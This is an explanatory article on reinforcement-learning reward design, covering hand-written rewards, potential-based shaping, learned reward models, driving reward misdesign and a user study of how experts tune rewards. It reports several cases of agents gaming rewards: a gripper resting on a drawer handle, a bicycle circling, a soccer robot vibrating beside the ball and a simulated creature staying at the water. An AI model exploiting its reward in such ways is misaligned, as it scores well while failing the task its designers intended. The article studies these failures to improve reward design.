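# Hand-written reward functions, learned reward models, and methods that need neither

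## What does a reward function do, and where can it come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and designers use it to specify the task. They usually write it by hand, as a formula or a short program. They can also collect examples or judgements of good behaviour and train a model on them to output the number, or train the agent directly on that data without a reward model. These approaches require different work from the designer and fail in different ways.

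### An arm and a drawer

Opening a drawer with a robot arm is a standard exercise in the field, and it gives all the basic terms a concrete meaning. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for a single type of arm, including opening a drawer. Researchers still train on these tasks, and *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses some of them.

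The *state* is the situation at one moment, as far as the agent can observe it. In Meta-World it is a list of 39 numbers. They give the position of the gripper, how far apart its fingers are, the position and orientation of the drawer handle, the same measurements from the previous step and, in some experiments, the point the handle should reach. An *action* is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper through space and one sets the force of its fingers. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training is meant to improve the policy, which is usually a neural network.

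Then there is the reward. For the drawer, Yu and colleagues wrote a formula with two halves:

$$R = 5\,L(\text{distance from handle to target}) + 5\,L(\text{distance from gripper to handle})$$

The function $L$ equals 1 when a distance is within a small tolerance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The tolerance is 2 cm for the handle and 1 cm for the gripper, and the gripper's horizontal errors count three times as much as its vertical ones. A perfect step scores 10 points. This is a *dense* reward, since nearly every movement changes the score a little. A *sparse* reward for the same task would be 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. It is far easier to write, but an arm that starts by moving at random may never open the drawer, and so never receive a reward.

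Yu and colleagues also wrote a check for success, which requires the handle to be within 3 cm of its target. Such a check is a task metric, the measure that the designer cares about. They kept it separate from the reward because a reward total is a poor guide to whether a policy succeeds. Under the drawer formula, for example, an arm that rests its gripper on the handle for a full attempt of 500 steps without pulling collects about 2,500 points and leaves the drawer shut. Opening the drawer would earn more, so the formula does favour the right behaviour. But a gap between score and task makes reward hacking possible, where an agent scores high and fails at what the designer had in mind.

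### From single rewards to a return

The agent does not try to get the largest reward at each step. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose the gripper has come to rest against the front of the handle, where it can push but cannot pull. Staying there pays 5 points a step. To open the drawer the arm must back away and reach behind the handle, and for a moment that costs points. With invented numbers on the same ten-point scale, five steps might go like this:

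| Behaviour | Rewards, step by step | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the handle | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Back off, then pull | 3, 4, 7, 10, 10 | 26.1 | 8.6 |

An agent that maximised only its immediate reward would stay put at every step, because it would always face the same choice between 5 for staying and 3 for backing off. Summing rewards over time can make a temporary loss worth taking. Backing off gives a clearly higher total at $\gamma = 0.9$, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ later rewards shrink so fast that staying gives the higher total, even though the reward function is the same. The discount factor is therefore part of the task description. Yu and colleagues trained with 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and a steady one point per step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points.

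The *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. If the table included all future rewards, backing off would have a Q-value of 26.1 and staying would have 20.5. An agent that knew both values could take the action with the higher value.

The difficulty is that nobody hands the agent these values, and it cannot wait for the whole future before it updates them. Most algorithms use the fact that a return is one reward plus a discounted remainder:

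$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, meaning the expected return from there, averaged over the possible next states. In the example, the four steps after backing off have a return of 25.7, and 3 + 0.9 × 25.7 gives 26.1 again. After each real step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the left side towards the right side. Over many updates, the estimates for the first movements of an attempt come to reflect the high reward for an open drawer at the end.

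### The soft version

Many methods that learn from examples or comparisons rely on a variant of all this, called *soft* or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, set it out for the continuous movements that robots make. The agent earns its ordinary reward plus a bonus for the randomness, or entropy, of its own policy. A weight $\alpha$, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 1$ the best policy picks actions in proportion to $\exp(Q)$, and the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum:

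$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$$

For an arm that can move in any direction, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose the arm can hook the handle from behind, with a soft Q-value of 2, or grip it between its fingers, with a soft Q-value of 1. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the soft policy hooks 73 per cent of the time and grips 27 per cent of the time. The value of the state is the log of their sum, log(10.11), or about 2.31. An ordinary agent with the same two Q-values would hook every time and value the state at 2. The soft value is 0.31 higher because sometimes gripping lowers the average Q-value to 1.73 but the entropy bonus adds 0.58. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the bonus vanishes and the soft agent becomes an ordinary one.

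Haarnoja and colleagues wanted policies that learn several ways of doing a task, which helps with exploration and with later retraining. For the question of where rewards come from, a by-product of the mathematics matters more. Taking logarithms in the first formula gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

so the probabilities of a soft-optimal policy reveal how much better one action is than another. Data about which behaviour is good can then train the policy itself, where it might otherwise have trained a reward.

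### Three routes to an open drawer

Someone who wants the drawer open can write the reward formula as code, but the code needs the position of the handle, which a simulator provides directly. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) trains on the sparse success check instead of Meta-World's dense rewards, because dense rewards are hard to design in the real world without such exact measurements. There is also no single correct formula. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a different one for opening the same kind of drawer, with constants that someone had to choose (1,000, 0.01 and 0.08). More recently, language models have also written reward code. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses one to write it from the instruction "Open a drawer by its handle".

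The second route is to learn the reward from data and then optimise it. The person can supply several kinds of evidence about the task. A *demonstration* is a recording of the state and action at every step of the movement. A *success example* is an observation of the drawer already open, with no record of how it got that way. A *comparison* is a judgement that one short clip of the arm is better than another. Liu's course notes, *Reward Learning*, also include human ratings and feedback from AI models.

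Some of these forms are much easier to provide than others. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE* that suitable demonstrations are often prohibitively expensive, and that people find it much easier to compare two behaviours than to score one reliably. Success examples can also be easy to provide because, as Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) observe in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, a person can produce them by means the robot lacks, such as using two arms when the robot has one.

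A two-stage method fits a reward model to the data, whatever kind it is, and then uses the model's output as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. With success examples, the reward model can be a classifier that separates open drawers from other states, so the arm gets more reward the more its surroundings look like success. With comparisons, Lee and colleagues first let the arm explore without a task, so that the person has behavior worth judging. The person then compares pairs of clips, a neural network learns rewards consistent with those choices, and the policy trains on the rewards. These steps repeat with new clips from the improved policy, and the arm's past experience is rescored after every update of the reward model.

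The third route trains a policy or a value function from the data without a separate reward model. The simplest case copies demonstrations by training the policy to output the recorded action in each recorded state. For comparisons, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the link between policy and Q-function from the soft version to adjust the policy until the actions in the preferred clip are more probable relative to those in the other clip. For success examples, Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the current state and action will lead to success later, a method they call recursive classification of examples.

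The same pictures of open drawers can train a reward model or a value function, so the two routes can be compared fairly. The second route is "direct" only in the sense that the method never has to compute a reward, because a reward is still present in the mathematics. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, in problems small enough to store in a table, their method's updates match on average those of an ordinary algorithm whose reward is proportional to the probability that the current state solves the task.

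In their drawer experiment, they supplied 200 success examples, and in a follow-up test a single example did about as well. They made the examples by sampling positions for the open drawer from a range and placing the gripper on the handle each time. This meant deciding that success would include the gripper touching the handle, which took less effort than writing a reward formula but is the same sort of decision.

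### The complaint behind the direct route

Eysenbach and colleagues give two reasons for learning the value function directly. First, writing rewards by hand "can be laborious and demands considerable technical expertise", which limits reinforcement learning to people who can express a task mathematically. Second, the usual remedy, a two-stage method, removes the need to write a formula but adds a second model with its own *hyperparameters*, the settings that somebody must choose before training because the data do not determine them. The reward-learning methods they compared with their own differ in these settings. One gives a weight of 10 to a penalty that keeps the classifier smooth, while others give it 0, and they do not all use the same loss function. Their method should therefore leave, in their words, "fewer hyperparameters to tune and lines of code to debug".

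One can accept the first reason and reject the second, roughly as Lee and colleagues do. They describe the same trouble with engineered rewards, including agents that exploit them, and propose a learned reward model with a person in the loop to correct it. Hejna and colleagues disagree. They argue that the reinforcement learning stage makes preference methods needlessly hard to optimise, and they report that their direct method matched earlier ones while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters.

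The evidence in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* for the claim about hyperparameters is more mixed than its abstract suggests. On the manipulation tasks, the new method beat every method it was compared with, including those that learn a reward. But one of the losing methods also had no reward model, and it made progress only on the two easiest tasks, so removing the reward-learning stage cannot fully explain the new method's success. The new method also had settings of its own. It depended on looking ten steps ahead when computing its training targets, and for one task, picking an object out of a bin, Eysenbach and colleagues had to change how it combined two classifiers because the predictions were too small. But they found it fairly insensitive to the learning rate and to discount factors from 0.95 to 0.998.

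They also still used a hand-written measure, how far the drawer had moved, to find out whether the arm had learned to open it.

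## Why does writing a reward function by hand take so much work?

A sparse reward for the drawer, given only when the arm passes the success check, would match the task metric exactly. But until the arm first opens the drawer, every attempt scores zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured what this does to learning. An agent has to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with one opening. It sees only the squares near it, and the only reward comes at the goal in the far corner. By the end of training, the agents hardly ever stepped into the lava. They mostly failed by running out of time, and in 88 per cent of those attempts they had never got past the lava line because they could not find the opening.

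The usual remedy is reward shaping, which here means rewarding the agent for progress along the way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues note in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) that sparse rewards are less common in practice because current algorithms struggle to learn from them. A dense reward makes learning easier, but it also builds in the designer's guess about how to do the task. If that guess is wrong, the policy that earns the most reward may no longer be the one that does the task best. Much of the work of reward design goes into making the reward easier to learn from without changing which policy is best.

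### A bonus that pays for going in circles

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example in which a bicycle starts at the first of four positions. It loses 1 point for every move between positions and earns 100 for the final move from the fourth position to the goal, so riding straight there earns 97 points. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move forward between positions. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. With no discounting, a bicycle that repeats this forever collects more points than any ride to the goal.

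The designer can repair the bonus by charging for a move back exactly what a move forward pays:

| Behaviour | No bonus | Bonus for moving forward | Bonus forward, equal charge back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the charge in place, the loop costs 2 points, just as it did before anyone added a bonus.

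People have made this mistake in practice. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

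Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which would normally be higher for states closer to success. For each move from $s$ to a next state $s'$, the designer then adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The bicycle's four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has 9, and $\gamma$ is 1. To see why the additions cancel, take two moves in a row and discount the second:

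$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle state drops out. Over $T$ moves, every state between the first and the last drops out in the same way, which leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to 0. If the task can end, the designer sets the potential of every end state to 0. Either way, the return of every policy that starts from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the policies keep their ranking.

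The same result holds for single decisions. The best achievable Q-value of every action in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than this scheme or a positive linear transformation of the whole reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that individual moves around a loop can still earn a positive bonus under this scheme, and only the discounted total is the same for every policy.

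### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The guarantee holds for any potential, including a useless one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains that adding the shaping term has the same effect as starting the agent's Q-value estimates at $\Phi$ instead of at zero. A good potential is therefore a good guess at how valuable each state is. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which would make learning easy. But a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent.

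Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the guess matters. They trained ten agents on a version of the lava task with a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and ten on a version with a potential based on the length of the shortest safe path. Averaged over all of training, the success rate was 56 per cent with no shaping, 45 per cent with the straight-line potential and 84 per cent with the shortest-path potential. The difference between no shaping and the straight-line potential was within the noise. The bonus was safe in theory, but it clearly helped only when it encoded the way through the opening, and computing that bonus required a full map that the agents never saw.

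They also tried the unsafe kind of bonus, which rewarded steps closer to the goal but gave no penalty for steps away. None of 20 agents learned the task, either on the lava grid or on an easier one with a wall. An agent could move back and forth between two neighbouring squares and collect a discounted total of about 2 points, while reaching the goal gave at most 1.

Safe shaping also caused problems. The potential was −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal, but lava had to have potential 0 too, because it also ends an attempt. Halfway along, a step into the lava gave an immediate reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole attempt the difference cancels, as the theorem requires. Early in training, though, the agents responded to the immediate reward, and 53 per cent of attempts ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23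 per cent without shaping. On the wall task with a narrower view, three of ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every agent without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation for this, but it failed, so the cause is still unknown.

Potential-based shaping also has a more basic limit. It preserves the best policy for the reward the designer already has, so it does not help when that reward is wrong. For many tasks, nobody has a correct reward to start from.

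### How researchers wrote rewards for driving

Driving is such a task, because people want a car to arrive, avoid collisions, obey the law, keep its passengers comfortable and save fuel, and no single check covers all of that. Designers usually turn each wish into a term, multiply each term by a weight and add up the results. One published reward for the driving simulator CARLA has five terms, each based on a change since the previous step. It adds 1 point for every metre of progress towards the goal and 0.05 for every km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 times any increase in the share of the car that is on the pavement, 2 times any increase in the share that is in the other lane, and only 0.00002 times any increase in collision damage. The weights differ by a factor of up to 100,000, partly because the terms have different units.

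This example comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 review by Knox, Allievi and colleagues. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mainly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied 10 of them in detail, usually by writing to their authors. Eight of the 10 rewards are sums of three to five terms, compared with two in the drawer formula. Other tasks need even more. For example, the reward for the simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a common test problem, has eight weighted terms.

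Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, changed the weights or the terms, and trained again until they liked the result. Only one of the ten publications gave the full reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an attempt, and the length of a time step.

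Knox and colleagues object to using trial and error to tune the reward that is supposed to define the task, though they accept it for a shaping bonus kept separate from that reward. The weights may end up suited to one algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training run, and fail elsewhere. A comparison between algorithms also becomes unfair if the designer tuned the reward with one of them. In 2021 Knox and colleagues knew of no research that had measured these effects, and they suspected from informal conversations that the practice is common in other fields.

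A designer can apply eight proposed checks to a reward function without relying on a particular learning algorithm. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | An example from driving |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
| Ranking that people would reject | Crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked |
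| Wrong tolerance for risk | Frequent crashes are worth the extra arrivals |
| Loopholes | A car circles to collect reward for progress |
| Missing outcomes | No term covers comfort, so harsh braking costs nothing |
| Outcomes counted twice | A collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Researchers change weights until the trained car looks right |
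| Incomplete description | A publication omits the discount factor or the time step |

### How many crashes is an arrival worth?

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. Nearly everyone would rank a journey in which the car arrives safely above one in which it stays parked, and would rank both above one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. Knox and colleagues could estimate the totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. For example, one reward for motorway driving subtracts 10 points for a collision but adds 0.5 for overtaking and up to 1 point per time step for speed, so ten steps at top speed make up for a crash.

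The two rewards that passed still had to face a question about risk. One of them, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A car that waits out the 20-second limit, or 100 steps, scores −1. Suppose that a successful crossing takes 40 steps and a crash happens after 20. Then the crossing scores 0.6 and the crash −10.2. If $p$ is the chance of getting across, going and waiting have equal expected scores when

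$$0.6\,p - 10.2\,(1-p) = -1$$

which gives $p \approx 0.85$. Under these assumptions the reward favours driving even if one crossing in seven ends in a collision.

Knox and colleagues converted such break-even points into kilometres per crash and compared them with American accident statistics. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still break even. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where road safety doesn't matter, but the others were for ordinary driving.

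A designer might object that a realistic crash penalty would ruin training, because a car that still drives badly would correctly learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this conflict, which also arises with sparse rewards, is real, but they argue that the true penalty should not depend on how well the car currently drives. The designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, or begin training from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

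Some terms are themselves hard to define, and better weights would not fix that. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on this measure as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most people would much prefer the second service. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every term in money, which would remove the need for weights. Governments already price small changes in the risk of death (the US Department of Transportation used 11.6 million dollars per statistical life in 2020), but other outcomes, such as a passenger's fright at late braking, are harder to price.

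### Tuning one environment at a time

Even when a reward function has the right terms, adjusting their weights to correct behavior in one environment often makes behavior worse in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) propose that the designer write separate weights for each environment, which are then combined by statistical inference. The method builds on *inverse reward design*, which treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definitive statement of it.

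The method assumes that designers are imperfect but sensible. If a designer's true weights are $\theta$, the probability of writing down the weights $\tilde\theta$ for environment $M$ is

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R(\xi_{\tilde\theta};\, \theta)\big)$$

Here $\xi_{\tilde\theta}$ is the robot's best path in $M$ under the written weights, $R$ is how well that path scores under the true weights, and $\beta$ sets how careful the designer is assumed to be. Multiplying these probabilities across environments, and by a prior, shows which true weights are plausible. For example, a room with a vase and no person gives information about how far to stay from vases but almost none about people, so what the designer wrote about people for that room hardly affects the result.

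Ratner and colleagues tried this with 30 online participants on grid worlds and with 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone used both methods. Designing separately took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and in new environments the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible was 69.8 per cent smaller. However, the participants did not have to decide what they wanted, because the researchers showed them the desired path and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. In follow-up tests, the two methods did about equally well when every environment contained all the relevant features, and the time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

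*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses situations that the designer has not thought of. Its program keeps a range of plausible true weights and proposes the environment where the designer's next answer should narrow that range the most. The designer revises the weights, and the process repeats. He and Dragan tested the program by having 14 robotics experts from their own institution revise a six-term reward for a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. The experts worked in four rounds, with environments chosen by the program, by a simple measure of difficulty or at random. In new environments, the rewards revised with the program's choices led to the fewest violations across seven tests, which included collisions and leaving the road.

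Some of the environments the method found looked easy. On one nearly empty road, two other cars were enough to make the vehicle crash. In other environments, the vehicle nearly hit something without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found them. But the method needs a simulator, and it is slow because it must work out the best path for every combination of candidate weights and candidate environment.

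### Scoring a reward before training on it

Designers can now have language models draft reward code, but someone still has to judge whether a draft is any good, and training an agent to find out is expensive. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues propose a cheaper test, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some recorded attempts, the reward function ranks the same attempts by their totals, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

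$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs ranked the same way and $Q$ the number ranked in opposite ways. It runs from −1 to 1. Adding a potential-based shaping term does not change it in tasks without an end, so long as the attempts being compared start from the same distribution of states.

Their example again uses the parked car. Suppose a reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that arrives 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected total of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A cautious person would rank staying parked higher. The three outcomes and this policy make six pairs, and the reward's ranking agrees with the person's on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This reveals a problem with the reward, but the coefficient gives every pair the same weight, and the one disagreement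 here is about whether to accept a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

In their study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for a simulated creature that must manage hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues had already found that practitioners struggle to write good rewards for this task. With only the formulas, participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time. With the coefficient, they did so 93 per cent of the time and rated the work as less demanding. The ranking used to calculate the coefficient came from the task metric, which stood in for a human expert, and the comparison did not include the time needed to produce a ranking.

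Choosing between two formulas is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set all eight weights for Lunar Lander themselves. Five saw only the total reward for each recorded attempt, while six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the coefficient touched down on the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

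The coefficient reduced the number of adjustments only slightly. Participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not. The coefficient also depended on an expert's comparisons of 148 pairs of video clips, and the expert in this case was one of the researchers. Comparisons like these can train a reward model without anyone setting weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues later did this, using a smoothed version of the coefficient as the training objective.

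## How do hand-written reward functions fail?

A designer who watches a trained agent misbehave often cannot tell what is wrong with the reward function. The reward may encode the wrong task, so that the policy with the highest return is one nobody wants. It may encode the right task in some environments but not in others. Or it may encode the right task everywhere but produce a good agent only with a particular learning algorithm, learning rate or discount factor. These faults need different fixes. A better algorithm does not help when the reward encodes the wrong task, and a designer who rewrites a correct reward because one algorithm performed poorly with it may well make it worse.

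Trial and error makes the faults hard to tell apart, because the designer mostly sees the finished agent. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities. Of these, 22 had used trial and error on their most recent reward function, and 18 had judged the reward by watching the agent after training. When performance stalled, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole.

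### A creature that must drink before it can eat

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of this practice in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with some walls in between. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. To eat, it must be at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, but it then has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is fed.

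A reward function for this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | first number | second number |
| Fed | third number | fourth number |

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric. Many people would want to add a reward for not being thirsty, since the agent has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. All 30 had studied or worked with reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. Participants each tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all (97 per cent) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

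The researchers then checked each submitted reward using value iteration, a method that plans from the full rules of the grid instead of training an agent by trial and error. They found the best policy under the participant's reward and counted how often it ate. The reward was valid for a layout if that policy ate as often as the best policy for the task metric. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants, or 53 per cent, had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

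### Why the agent never leaves the water

Participant P25 submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], having ranked the four situations by how good they seemed. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being free of thirst mattered more than being free of hunger. Each number looks reasonable, but according to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

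A rough calculation shows why. Assume that a drink always leaves the agent free of thirst for that step, so standing at the water pays 0.3 a step. Now suppose the food is $d$ steps away and thirst holds off during the walk there. The agent eats until thirst returns, which takes ten steps on average. On nine of those it is fed and not thirsty, and on the last it is fed and thirsty. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, and drinks once. The trip takes $2d + 11$ steps and earns

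$$0.3\,d + 9(1.0) - 0.35 - 1.0\,d + 0.3 = 8.95 - 0.7\,d$$

On the smaller of the study's two grids, which is 4×4, the food is 3 to 9 steps from the water. The table gives the average per step for P25's reward, the task metric and the reward of another participant, P23 ([−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]).

| Behaviour | P25's reward | P23's reward | Task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
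| Round trip, food 3 steps away | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Round trip, food 9 steps away | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Under both participants' rewards, the agent should fetch food when the food is close and stay at the water when the food is far. Under the task metric, the agent should always go for the food. The assumption about the walk is generous, because in the real grid the agent often gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back. Counting those wasted trips lowers P23's averages to about 0.62 and 0.39 and P25's to about 0.32 and −0.08, so under P25's reward even the short trip barely beats standing still. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that P23's reward was valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones.

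Setting the 0.3 to zero would not fix P25's reward. With food 9 steps away, the nine thirsty steps home at −1 each cancel the reward from the nine good meals, and the trip's total reward is still slightly negative. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty falls mostly on an agent that has just done what it was supposed to do.

Like P25, most participants (83 per cent) judged how good each situation is in itself. About 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them, P23, submitted a reward function that gives the agent 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, despite warning during the session that an agent rewarded for this would collect its reward at the water and not look for food.

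### The right task with the wrong settings

Booth and colleagues also looked for rewards that work with one learner and fail with another. They let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1, threw out combinations that obviously rewarded the agent for staying at the water, and kept 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, storing the Q-value estimates in a table. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed over 2,000 attempts, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again.

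They compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, which works like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They then repeated the exercise with four algorithms and 107 rewards that the participants had written. In addition to Q-learning, they used DDQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and A2C and PPO, which train a policy network alongside a value network.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall correlation |
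|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.04 means that two rewards keep their order 52 per cent of the time when the discount factor changes, and 0.12 means 56 per cent. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. Knowing which of two rewards did better at one discount factor therefore barely helps predict which will do better at another.

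These correlations somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the 5,196 rewards probably encode the wrong task, and for those, changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. Some of the reshuffling may come from this change rather than from a weakness in the learner.

Two rewards in the study, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1], both ignore thirst, and each is the task metric multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Since every attempt lasts 200 steps, both rank all policies exactly as the task metric does. At a discount factor of 0.5, [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] was among the three best rewards. At 0.99, over 1,000 new runs, it produced about 9 fed steps per attempt, compared with about 49 for [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. A likely reason is that a penalty of one point per step forever adds up to −100 at 0.99 but only −2 at 0.5, so at 0.99 a learner whose estimates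 start near zero has far more to correct before it can tell good actions from bad.

The most striking gap between algorithms came from the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Over 5,000 attempts, agents trained with DDQN were fed for an average of 232,055 steps, or 46 per attempt. Agents trained with A2C were fed for 107 steps in total, or about one every 47 attempts. Booth and colleagues had picked this case because it was extreme, and extreme results tend to shrink when repeated. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, still a large and statistically significant difference.

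The simplest rewards did fairly well. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the task metric itself. The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which ranked first at a discount factor of 0.99, did at least as well in new runs as the rewards that had ranked first at 0.8 and 0.5, but others beat it at the higher learning rate. In harder tasks, a sparse reward may not be enough.

### Did the experts overfit?

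Booth and colleagues use *overfitting* to describe choosing a reward that suits one learner at the expense of others. To test for it, they retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using their own standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier, discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 attempts (4 per attempt). Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had overfitted.

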